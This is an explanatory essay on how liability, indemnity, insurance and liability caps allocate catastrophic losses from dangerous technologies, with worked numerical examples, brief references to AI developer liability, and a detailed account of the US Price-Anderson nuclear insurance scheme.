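# Liability and Indemnification as Ways to Govern Dangerous New Technologies

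## What do liability, indemnity and insurance each do with a loss?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Courts and legislatures use it to settle who bears the loss when a car, a medicine or a power station injures people. Insurance and indemnity shift that cost to another payer. These arrangements usually work well for ordinary accidents. If a driver hits a cyclist, for example, the driver owes damages and the driver's insurer pays them. They work less well when a technology could do more harm than its makers can pay for. Nuclear power raised that problem in the 1950s, space launch and mass vaccination raised it later, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises it now. Unless a rule or a contract names another payer, the victims bear whatever part of the loss the company cannot pay.

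### Tort law and what a claimant must prove

A tort is an act or omission, other than a breach of contract, that causes a kind of harm for which courts will grant a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, lists at least three purposes of tort law: compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. Judges built much of it case by case, although legislatures have since added to it and in places overridden it. Tort law matters most to third parties, meaning people harmed by a company with which they have no contract. Unlike a customer, someone who lives downwind of a chemical plant can't avoid the risk by refusing to buy, and often has no claim except in tort.

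Negligence is liability only for those who failed to take reasonable care. It is the general rule, and according to the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it governs every activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others. Take a driver who looks down at a phone and hits a pedestrian. To recover damages, the pedestrian must prove four elements:

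- Duty: the driver owed the pedestrian reasonable care, as every motorist does to other people on the road.
- Breach: the driver fell short of that duty by looking at the phone.
- Causation: the pedestrian would have escaped injury had the driver been watching, and the link between the breach and the injury is direct enough. Courts do not usually make a defendant pay for consequences that nobody could reasonably have anticipated.
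- Damage: the pedestrian suffered a kind of harm that the courts recognize, such as a broken leg.

A claim can fail on any of these. If the pedestrian ran out so late that an attentive driver would have hit them too, the driver owes nothing, even if they were using a phone. Courts are also reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as a shop's lost sales while the police close the street, and Ramakrishnan describes the duty to avoid emotional injury as similarly narrow. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors stricter liability for AI developers, points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when deciding breach, a court will consider whether a driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on others.

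Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, even if they took reasonable care. If a neighbor's pet tiger mauls a passer-by, the neighbor must pay, however strong the cage was. US courts apply the same rule to other activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, in *Strict Liability* (2012), traces the modern German form to a Prussian railway statute of 1838 and recounts how the legislature has since extended it to one dangerous technology after another. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage, but the operator bears the loss from accidents that happen despite proper care, which the victim would bear under negligence. Wagner adds that the two rules differ less in practice than in theory, because judges expect more precautions from anyone who runs a more dangerous activity.

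Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and boiling water scalds the owner, the owner must prove that a commercial seller sold the kettle, that it was already defective at the time, and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone at the factory was careless. Lawyers usually call this strict liability and justify it on the grounds that a business can bear or insure the loss more easily than a consumer can. Writing about the European rules, Wagner accepts the label for manufacturing defects, where one kettle in a batch comes out wrong and the maker is liable even if no reasonable precaution would have caught it. He disputes it for bad designs and missing warnings, because a court then has to work out what a diligent manufacturer would have done, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer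 was negligent.

Ordinary damages are compensatory, so a careless driver who does $3,000 of damage to a fence owes its owner $3,000. Punitive damages are added to that compensation to punish or deter. A landlord might have to pay them if he knows that a boiler leaks carbon monoxide and disconnects the alarm to stop tenants complaining. Punitive damages are exceptional. Weil told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that current US law requires malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages.

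Large accidents also tend to involve more than one possible defendant. When an employee negligently injures someone while doing their job, the employer generally owes the damages, so claimants usually sue the company rather than the employee. When several companies contributed to the same injury, most US states apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them. That company must then recover the others' shares from them.

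### Insurance, indemnity, caps and immunity

A judgment settles who owes the victim, but someone else often pays. Under an insurance policy, a company pays a regular premium and the insurer pays claims up to a stated limit. The insurer can afford this because it collects premiums from many customers, most of whom will not have a serious accident that year. Insurers divide the largest risks among themselves. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2024), a study by the auditors of the US Congress, describes how weapons manufacturers buy a single policy from many insurers at once, because no single insurer will provide as much cover as they need. In one such policy, the insurers' shares ranged from 2 to 17.5 percent.

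An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay the losses or legal liabilities of another. The California provision in Justia's *CA Ins Code § 22* (2016) defines insurance as a contract to indemnify someone against loss from an uncertain event, so insurance is one kind of indemnity, sold by a firm that pools many risks. Other private indemnities are usually clauses in contracts about something else. For example, a builder might promise a homeowner to cover any claim that arises if scaffolding falls on a passer-by. The builder's own assets back that promise, rather than a pool of premiums. California law, as set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, treats such a promise as an undertaking to save another person from the legal consequences of someone's conduct. The Supreme Court of California has accepted that an indemnity can also arise from the fairness of the circumstances, without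 an express promise. However, under the provisions in Justia's *California Civil Code Sections 2772-2784.5* (2005), a promise to indemnify someone for a future act is void if that person knows, when acting, that the act is unlawful.

A private indemnity does not normally take away the victim's claim. The passer-by can still sue the homeowner, who can then claim the money from the builder. If the builder has gone out of business, the homeowner bears the loss.

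In a state indemnity, the government promises to cover a loss with taxpayers' money. UK Government Investments, which advises British ministries on such commitments, describes an indemnity as protection similar to insurance, and cites one that the government provides to nuclear operators for a charge. Many state indemnities are free to the company but come with conditions. *Federal Government Indemnification of Government Contractors* (1988), a review by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, found that some statutes require the contractor to buy whatever insurance is available, so that the government pays only for losses above that cover. It also found that indemnities commonly exclude willful misconduct. Under one US contract clause, reproduced by FindLaw, the government covers a contractor's liability to third persons for death, injury or property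 damage from an "unusually hazardous" risk, to the extent that the contractor's required financial protection does not. According to GAO, the government's exposure may have no upper limit. The indemnity costs the government almost nothing until an accident happens, and ACUS found hardly any claims under these clauses in their first 30 years.

A liability cap limits the total that a party can be legally made to pay, and an immunity bars the claim altogether. To the company, they can look much like an indemnity, but nobody else takes over the cost, so it stays with the victims unless the legislature sets up a separate fund for them. Governments are immune from suit except where they have waived that immunity. In 2005 Congress protected American gun makers and dealers from liability for crimes that other people commit with their products. Weil cites this law as a political decision to keep liability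 from serving as an indirect form of gun control.

### One accident under five regimes

These arrangements can be compared using an imagined case in which a company takes reasonable care, but its plant explodes and does $10 billion of harm, all of it death, injury and property damage to third parties. The company has a liability policy that pays up to $1 billion, and $3 billion of other assets that victims can reach. The cap, where there is one, limits liability to $2 billion, and the state indemnity covers losses above $2 billion without limit. Both are combined with strict liability. The example leaves out legal costs, past premiums, punitive damages and emergency relief. The insurance is deliberately modest. In 2024 Weil told Filan that, as he understood it, the largest policies paid up to around $10 billion, but few companies carry anything close to that.

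| Regime | Company | Insurer | Taxpayer | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, company was careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Negligence, company was careless | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Strict liability | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Strict liability, capped at $2 billion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Strict liability, state indemnity above $2 billion | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Immunity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

*Who bears the $10 billion loss, in billions of dollars. Negligence has two rows because the outcome depends on the company's conduct.*

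Under strict liability the company owes all $10 billion and pays $4 billion, counting its insurer's share. It is judgment-proof for the remaining $6 billion, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. A liability cap of $5 billion would have changed nothing, because the company can pay only $4 billion. If the law had required the company to carry $5 billion of insurance, the insurer would have paid $5 billion and the victims' uncompensated loss would have fallen from $6 billion to $2 billion.

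The cap and the state indemnity cost the company the same amount. They differ only in who bears $8 billion of the loss, which falls on the victims under the cap and on taxpayers under the indemnity. The indemnity also depends on the liability rule, because the state covers only what the company is liable for. Under a negligence rule, a careful company would have had no liability for the state to cover, so the victims would have received nothing.

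The size of the loss also matters, because the three regimes produce different results only when it is large. In an accident that did $800 million of harm, the insurer would have paid every victim in full under strict liability, with or without the cap or the indemnity.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, is a real example of the strict liability row. It went into bankruptcy in 2019 after a series of wildfires. Greentech Media's *PG&E Officially Files for Bankruptcy Protection* put its estimated fire liabilities at $30 billion, against about $1.5 billion of liability insurance. On paper the company had $71 billion in assets and $52 billion in debts, yet the fire victims were not paid in full. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the Fire Victim Trust held just over $14 billion when claims were on course to exceed $19 billion, while separate settlements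 paid governments and insurance companies entirely in cash. The trust scheduled its last payment for October 14, 2026, bringing the total to 71.25 percent of each approved claim.

Losses in the "victims" column may fall partly on the victims' insurers, and so on everyone who buys home insurance. Of the $25.5 billion that PG&E set aside for wildfire claims, $11 billion was for insurers that had already paid householders and then sought to recover the money from the utility.

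Which regime is best depends on whether its main purpose is to compensate victims or to prevent harm. The state indemnity is clearly best for compensation, since it is the only regime in the table under which every victim recovers in full. Prevention depends on how much the company itself stands to lose, and here the indemnity does no better than the cap, because either one cuts the company's own bill from $3 billion to $1 billion. A company may take less care if someone else will bear the loss. The British Government Actuary's Department's *GAD support for government's management of uncertain liabilities* calls this danger moral hazard, and says any indemnity should preserve incentives for prudence as well as pay adequate compensation.

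Weil argues that the cap on American nuclear liability makes sense only if liability's main purpose is compensation. But a cap alone compensates victims less than uncapped strict liability does, by $2 billion in the table. A cap helps victims only if it comes with something else, such as compulsory insurance or public money. Even uncapped strict liability, which puts everything the company owns at risk, leaves victims with $6 billion of the loss.

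## How does the threat of paying damages change what a company does?

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Economists prefer the liability rule that minimizes the total cost of accidents and their prevention. They include prevention because a chemical plant can always add another valve or inspector, and at some point the next one costs more than the harm it would prevent. This standard is narrow, and even Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which also counts the benefits of the activity, leaves out how fairly the losses fall and what the courts cost to run.

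### Who should take care, and how much

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi described the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply. Suppose sparks from passing trains burn $50,000 of a farmer's crops each year. The railway could stop the fires by fitting spark guards for $5,000 a year, while the farmer could stop them only by leaving a strip of land bare, which would cost $20,000. The railway is the least-cost avoider, and if it has to pay for the fires, it will fit the guards. Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that researchers usually consider the developer the least-cost avoider for AI, because the operator can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous.

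Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that the idea is limited because it assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, with a single all-or-nothing precaution. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so courts also need a way to decide how much care is enough.

Judge Learned Hand offered a test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

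The formula also works for much larger risks. Suppose a company's facility has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm to third parties, and safety work costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. B is $200 million. P is the reduction in probability, half a percentage point, because the work wouldn't prevent every accident. P times L is therefore $250 million. This is more than the work costs, so the company ought to do it, and society gains $50 million a year.

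If *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm it would cause, the total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. Economists define the best level of care, *x\**, as the point where one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Both main liability rules lead a company to choose *x\**, at least in the simplest version of the theory. Under strict liability, the company pays for its precautions and for any harm, so its total costs are the same as society's, and it keeps them as low as it can. Under negligence, the court sets the standard of due care at *x\**. A company that meets the standard pays only for its precautions. If it spends less, it also becomes liable for accidents, which costs it more overall. According to Shavell, the economist John Brown first proved these results in 1973.

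Strict liability, however, only requires a court to measure the harm, while negligence also requires it to work out what the best level of care would have been and what the defendant actually did. Some precautions are almost impossible for others to observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts can't include these in the standard of care, so negligence does nothing to encourage them, while strict liability does.

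### Care and the level of activity

A company decides both how carefully to do something and how much of it to do. Shavell's 1980 article showed that negligence controls only the first decision. A driver who takes due care owes nothing to the pedestrians he hits, so he has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Every extra mile still adds to the expected number of accidents, so people drive too much. Likewise, careful taxi drivers have no accident costs to recover, so competition pushes fares down to the cost of running the taxi, and customers take more rides than they would if the fare included the harm to pedestrians. Under strict liability, the fare rises by the expected harm per ride, and demand falls.

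In the $50 billion example, the facility still has a 0.5 percent chance of an accident each year after the safety work. The expected loss is $250 million a year, and the $200 million spent on safety brings the total to $450 million. Suppose the facility is worth $300 million a year to the company and its customers, after all its other costs. Society would be better off without it. Under negligence, a careful company pays for the safety work but not for accidents, so it keeps the facility open. Under strict liability, a company that could pay for the accident faces the full $450 million and closes the facility. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for activities that remain dangerous even when companies are careful.

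US courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. His earlier reasoning about activity levels used the example of driving, a very common activity.

Victims make choices too, and strict liability can lead them to expose themselves to too much risk because they expect compensation. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' levels of care can give both injurers and victims the right incentives about how much of an activity to engage in. To choose correctly, each would have to bear the whole loss. That would happen if injurers paid the state and victims received nothing, but then the law would no longer compensate victims. This problem matters less when victims can do little to avoid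 the harm, as with most people who live downwind of a reactor.

The effect of liability also depends on whether the victims are customers. Diners avoid restaurants they know are likely to poison them, so owners have a reason to keep their kitchens clean even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans up attracts no more customers, and liability has more to add. Third parties have no such influence over a company's sales. Trout (2025) reviews the later literature in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and concludes that liability generally does less to encourage care toward customers than toward third parties, because markets already encourage some care toward customers.

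### Companies that cannot pay

All this assumes that the company can pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since either takes everything they have. If the company in the example has $10 billion in assets, a $50 billion accident can cost it only $10 billion. Halving the chance of the accident then saves the company half a percent of $10 billion, or $50 million a year. The safety work costs $200 million, so the company does not do it, although it would save society $250 million.

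The company also has too strong an incentive to operate. Without the safety work, its expected liability for accidents is $100 million a year, so it will run the facility whenever the benefit exceeds that sum, even though the expected harm is $500 million. Shavell's own example was an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose.

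Shavell found that when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, negligence gives it more reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, care only makes a payment less likely, whereas under negligence it removes the liability. With the figures above, a strictly liable company would do the safety work only if it had at least $40 billion to lose, because half a percent of $40 billion is $200 million. Under negligence, $20 billion would be enough, because the work would eliminate a 1 percent chance of losing everything. But this advantage depends on courts holding a careless company liable for every accident. If the company can escape liability for a particular accident by proving that it would have happened even with the safety work, the threshold returns to $40 billion. Even under negligence, the company has too much reason to operate.

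A small effect works in the other direction. The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed that a company close to insolvency pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect, which makes care cheaper for the company. Trout notes that this matters little for improbable disasters. In the example, the effect is worth about $1 million a year, compared with a shortfall of $150 million.

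Trout also cites studies of environmental liability as strong evidence that real firms behave as Shavell predicted. One is the economist Judson Boomhower's study of drilling companies, which Trout takes to show that compulsory insurance can help.

Companies in this position have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for $50 billion of cover would be $500 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. Four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

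Shavell considers several remedies and thinks none is complete. The law could require a minimum level of assets, but this would shut out some firms that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant might cause $100,000 of harm on average and several million dollars at worst. A $2 million requirement would exclude some owners who could comfortably pay for the average harm. Courts could extend liability to a parent company or to shareholders, which helps if they have assets and can control what the company does. Prison can deter managers who have no more money to lose, but criminal punishment is expensive for society. The law could also make insurance compulsory, so that the company pays premiums in advance to cover harm it could not pay for itself.

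### Harms that never lead to a successful lawsuit

Liability also deters companies less when injured people don't sue, or sue and lose. They may not know what made them ill, or may be unable to prove it. A company that pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes will take too little care, even if it is rich.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that when a company sometimes escapes liability for harm it causes, courts should raise the damages in the cases that succeed. They should multiply the harm by one divided by the probability that the company is held liable. If a factory is held liable for one in four injuries of $10,000 each, the court should award $40,000 in the case that succeeds, with $10,000 as compensation and $30,000 as punitive damages. The factory then pays an average of $10,000 per injury, the same as if every victim won $10,000.

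On this theory, punitive damages are meant to make up for injuries the defendant never paid for, and a court should ordinarily award them only if the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. US law puts more weight on how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages against a corporation do much to punish the guilty, since shareholders and customers often pay instead of the employees responsible.

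The multiplier is much less useful for catastrophes. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* criticizes earlier writers for treating injurers who escape detection and injurers who run out of money as one problem. Larger damages can fix only the first. Suppose the company in the example has $60 billion, enough to pay for the accident in full, but victims have only a 40 percent chance of proving their case. The correct multiplier is 2.5, which would raise damages to $125 billion. The company can pay less than half of that, so the safety work saves it only $120 million a year, and it still doesn't spend the $200 million. Weil's proposal for AI avoids this by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that a developer could afford.

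### Moral hazard and expected rescues

Insurance transfers a loss to someone who can pay it, but it also creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, writes that this worry led to early resistance to selling liability insurance. The Soviet Union banned it, apparently for the same reason.

Whether insurance makes a company more or less careful depends on what the insurer can observe. If the company in the example had to buy full cover from an insurer that could check its safety work, the premium would be $500 million without the work and $250 million with it. The company would save $250 million by spending $200 million, so it would do the work. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same either way, and the work would save the company nothing. The company would have even less reason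 to be careful than it had without insurance, when $10 billion of its own was at risk.

Shavell expects insurers to do better with safety equipment, which they can inspect, than with everyday conduct. In his example, a utility worth $200 million must buy a $1 billion policy for its reactor. It might then stop paying for extra staff training if the insurer can't judge the training's quality. Insurers limit this problem by inspecting their customers and making them pay part of each claim.

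The prospect of a government rescue can have the same effect without any contract. Trout calls this charity hazard. If the company with $10 billion thinks there is an even chance that the government would pay its damages and leave its owners' assets intact, its expected loss from an accident falls to $5 billion. The safety work then saves it $25 million a year instead of $50 million. Emergency aid to victims does not weaken the company's incentives if the company still owes the damages. An expected rescue is worse than an insurance policy in one respect, because nobody sets a premium or inspects the plant beforehand.

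### Races and optimistic companies

Competition can discourage safety work even in a company that could pay every claim. Suppose the $200 million of safety work delays a product, and a rival takes $100 million of profit as a result. The work now costs the company $300 million, more than the $250 million it would save. If the rival serves the same customers equally well, the lost profit has only moved from one firm to another, so society still gains from the work. The problem eases if every firm has to make the same investment, because then none falls behind by making it.

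Competition can lead firms to spend more or less on safety. According to Trout, when customers can see which product is safer and can easily switch, firms may even spend too much on safety to win them over. But competition discourages safety research with large upfront costs, because a firm in a crowded market has fewer sales over which to recover them. Rivals may also benefit from the research without paying for it.

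The effect of liability also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. In an auction, the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize is worth, which is known as the winner's curse. Similarly, the firms that push ahead with a dangerous technology tend to be those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose that five companies, each with enough money to pay for a $50 billion accident, are considering the facility described above, which is worth $300 million a year. The true yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent. The companies estimate it at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 percent, which is about right on average. Under strict liability, the three with the higher estimates expect the facility to cost more than it is worth, so they don't build it. The two that underestimate the risk expect accident costs of $125 million and $250 million, so they do. They also take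 too little care, skipping the safety work because at their estimates it would save less than the $200 million it costs.

Trout argues that compulsory insurance reduces this problem because it replaces a cost the company may never believe it will face with a premium it has to pay now, and bases that premium on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Insurers can suffer from the winner's curse too, since the one that most underestimates a risk will offer the lowest price. Trout cites evidence that insurers add a charge for uncertainty, probably to guard against this, but also acknowledges critics who have found them underpricing risks to gain market share.

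### Caps and indemnities in the $50 billion example

The table shows how much the safety work would save the company under different arrangements. All of them use strict liability, and the company considers only its average costs. The company has $10 billion in assets in every row except the first. The cap limits its liability to $2 billion, and under each indemnity the state pays everything above $2 billion.

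| Arrangement | Expected yearly bill without the safety work | Expected yearly bill with it | Saving | Does the company spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company can pay the full $50 billion | 500 | 250 | 250 | Yes |
| Company has $10 billion | 100 | 50 | 50 | No |
| Liability cap | 20 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Free state indemnity | 20 | 10 | 10 | No |
| State indemnity, flat premium | 500 | 490 | 10 | No |
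| State indemnity, premium falls with risk | 500 | 250 | 250 | Yes |

*Millions of dollars a year. The bills include damages and any premium, but not the $200 million cost of the safety work.*

The cap and the free indemnity each reduce the company's incentive from $50 million to $10 million. This doesn't change its decision here, because it was not going to do the work anyway, but it would change its decision about cheaper precautions. If another way of halving the risk cost $30 million, the company would pay for it with $10 billion at stake, but not with a $2 billion cap or a free indemnity.

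If the state instead charges a premium based on risk for the $48 billion it covers, a fair premium is $480 million at a 1 percent risk and $240 million at 0.5 percent. The safety work then saves the company $240 million in premiums and $10 million in expected damages. The total, $250 million, equals society's gain. Victims also receive full compensation. The company has to consider whether the facility is worth running, because it now costs $450 million a year even with the safety work.

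This arrangement has to be compulsory. Otherwise the company's expected bill is only $100 million, and it has no reason to volunteer to pay $450 million. The state also has to be able to tell whether the company has done the safety work. If it charges a flat $480 million, the company still has to consider whether to operate, but has almost no reason to operate safely. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about private insurance. Requiring it tends to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but can weaken incentives when they can't.

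A cap does less harm when it is high and the law requires companies to carry insurance up to it. Trout favors this combination for AI, with a cap well above what developers could pay on their own. In the example, if premiums rose and fell with the risk, the company would do the safety work under any cap above $40 billion.

### When should the state regulate safety directly?

The state could simply order the company to do the safety work. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that decide whether this is better than leaving it to liability:

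- Knowledge: A company usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and how to reduce them. Liability lets the company use that knowledge, while a regulator who knows less may demand the wrong precautions. Sometimes the regulator knows more, for instance because it has accident records from a whole industry.
- Ability to pay: If the company can't pay for the harm it might do, liability is too weak. A safety order applies equally to a company with $10 billion and one with $100 billion.
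- Chance of escaping a lawsuit: If victims are unlikely to sue or to identify who harmed them, liability is again too weak, and a regulator can act without waiting for them.
- Administrative cost: Courts have work to do only after someone has suffered harm, whereas a regulator has to supervise companies that would never have had an accident. A single lawsuit can be very expensive, though.

Shavell concludes that existing practice is broadly sensible. It relies mainly on liability to control ordinary accidents, in which the injurer is usually known and can often pay, and gives regulation a larger role in controlling serious dangers to health and the environment.

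Neither liability nor regulation is enough for a new technology that could cause a catastrophe, because its makers cannot pay for the worst accidents and its regulators don't yet know which precautions work. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyzes this combination of problems and finds that using both tools is generally better than using either alone. A regulator can require the precautions it understands, and liability then gives companies a reason to take others that only they know about. Liability can also make a company pay for the harm it still causes after following the safety rules, which the rules themselves usually don't do. A company that obeys an order to do the $200 million of safety work still imposes $250 million a year of expected harm on other people, and the order does not make it pay for any of that.

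Regulation should sometimes replace lawsuits altogether. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes about whether a company should have taken a precaution. A company that fears a mistaken verdict may abandon an activity that benefits many people who never pay for it. They find that protecting companies that comply with regulation from lawsuits may be efficient when those wider benefits exceed the harm a company could do by taking too few precautions. For a technology whose worst accident would cost $50 billion, whether regulation should replace lawsuits depends on the size of the wider benefits and the competence of the regulator.

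## How does the United States insure and cap nuclear liability?

The United States governs nuclear power through both regulation and liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and sets their safety rules, while the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who pays if a reactor harms the public. The Act requires reactor owners to buy insurance, spreads the cost of a large accident across the industry, and caps total liability. Congress has amended it many times, and taxpayers now carry much less of the risk from commercial reactors than they did at first.

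### The bargain of 1957

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors, but they couldn't buy nearly enough insurance. Insurers had no past nuclear claims to base prices on and only a few planned reactors to spread losses across, so even as a pool they would cover no more than $60 million. WASH-740, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the government, estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause $7 billion in property damage.

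A company with too few assets to pay damages might have entered the industry without a liability cap, but General Electric and the large utilities had far more to lose. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that consultants prepared for the NRC, power companies and equipment suppliers said they would probably stay out of the industry unless Congress limited their liability. Francis McCune of General Electric testified to this in 1957, and industry representatives made the same case at later renewals. They stood to gain from a cap, so Congress had reason to discount their claims, but the threat was believable because private insurers offered only $60 million of coverage and a severe accident could cause an estimated $7 billion in property damage.

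Under the original Act, an operator carried $60 million of private insurance and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices. In exchange for this limit on their claims, victims had access to money that a bankrupt utility could not have paid.

The government charged operators a small fee for its promise to indemnify them. The Act, now part of the US Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets the fee at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat that a reactor can produce. At that rate, the operator of a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would pay $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of cover. Like the flat premium in the earlier example, the fee does not fall if the operator runs the reactor more safely.

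### Who would pay for an accident today

The first $500 million would come from insurance on the site where the accident happened. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells all of these policies. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A site with several reactors needs only one $500 million policy. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so householders can't claim on their own insurance.

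Above $500 million, every owner of a large reactor, one that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, contributes, wherever the accident happened. These contributions are called retrospective premiums because the industry pays them only after an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10* (2026) limits them to $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, and to $24,714,000 in any one year. In July 2025 the NRC counted 95 reactors in the pool, including 94 operating reactors and Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, which no longer operates but still participates. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, each owner also pays a surcharge of up to 5 percent of the maximum premium.

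| Layer | Calculation | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | One policy | 500 |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.026 million | 15,012 |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.901 million | 751 |
| Total | | 16,263 |

*The money available after an accident at a large reactor, calculated from the NRC's figures.*

This total of about $16.3 billion, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) also gives, is both the size of the fund and the liability cap, because the Act limits the industry's liability to what the layers can supply.

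In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, strict liability alone left victims $6 billion short. Under Price-Anderson, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each reactor. The yearly limit would spread the owners' payments over five calendar years. In the first year the industry could owe only about $2.3 billion in premiums, so the NRC would have to ask Congress for an advance or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury. Later premiums would repay the money with interest.

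The scheme works only if owners can pay when the money is due. Each year they must give the NRC evidence of a guarantee, such as a bond, a letter of credit, or accounts showing that they could raise the cash within three months. If an owner doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien on everything it owns. If the owner can afford to reimburse the NRC but refuses, the NRC can suspend and eventually revoke its license.

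The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner, and the Act does not compensate it for the loss of its plant. Separate NRC rules require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating the reactor.

### When claims exceed the cap

An accident that did $50 billion of harm would exceed the cap by $33.7 billion. Once a federal court found that claims might exceed the cap, insurers and other payers could distribute only 15 percent of the capped amount, about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court would then divide the money under a plan that reserved some of it for illnesses that might not appear for years, so that the first people to file could not exhaust the fund.

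The Act commits Congress to review such an accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. Within 90 days of the court's finding, the president must send Congress an estimate of the shortfall, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. The Senate then has 60 days of session to approve a plan, under rules that limit debate to ten hours. Congress could raise the money through general taxation or a new charge on reactor owners.

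This undertaking is weaker than an indemnity because the Act sets aside no money for the shortfall, and Congress could decide after an accident to pay less than the full amount. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the NRC has concluded that the two layers would cover most of the accidents it considers possible, but not some rare and very severe ones. They put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion, about 12 times the American cap.

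The cap also depends on the number of reactors in the pool rather than the harm one reactor could do. Each reactor that leaves the pool lowers the cap by $166 million, unless Congress or the NRC raises the premium.

### Whom victims sue and what they have to prove

An operator is rarely the only company that might be liable for an accident. Victims might also sue the manufacturer of a faulty valve, for example, or the engineers who maintained it. Price-Anderson directs the cost of all these claims to the operator's insurance and the industry's retrospective premiums, an arrangement known as economic channeling. Victims may still sue the manufacturer, but they don't need to, and it does not pay from its own funds. Many other countries use legal channeling, which bars claims against the manufacturer.

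The protection covers anyone who may be legally liable, whatever their connection to the plant. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the protection covered the plant's owners and every company that had supplied equipment, design, engineering or maintenance.

Foreign investors still worry about being held liable. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japan's part in a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama had stalled over liability. According to the summary in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), Japanese lenders feared having to pay for a meltdown. The US Commerce Department had assured them orally that they would not, but had not put this in legal terms.

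Channeling determines who pays, but victims may still have to prove fault. Many states had no strict liability rule for nuclear accidents in the 1960s, so in 1966 Congress created a category called the extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024) defines this as an event in which the authorities find both a substantial offsite release of radioactive material or radiation and substantial offsite damage, actual or probable.

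After such a finding, defendants can't argue that they took reasonable care, that the claimant was careless, or that they are immune as a charity or a public body. The claimant has to prove only the injury or damage, its cost, and that the released material caused it. This amounts to strict liability up to the cap. Defendants can still object if the claimant failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage.

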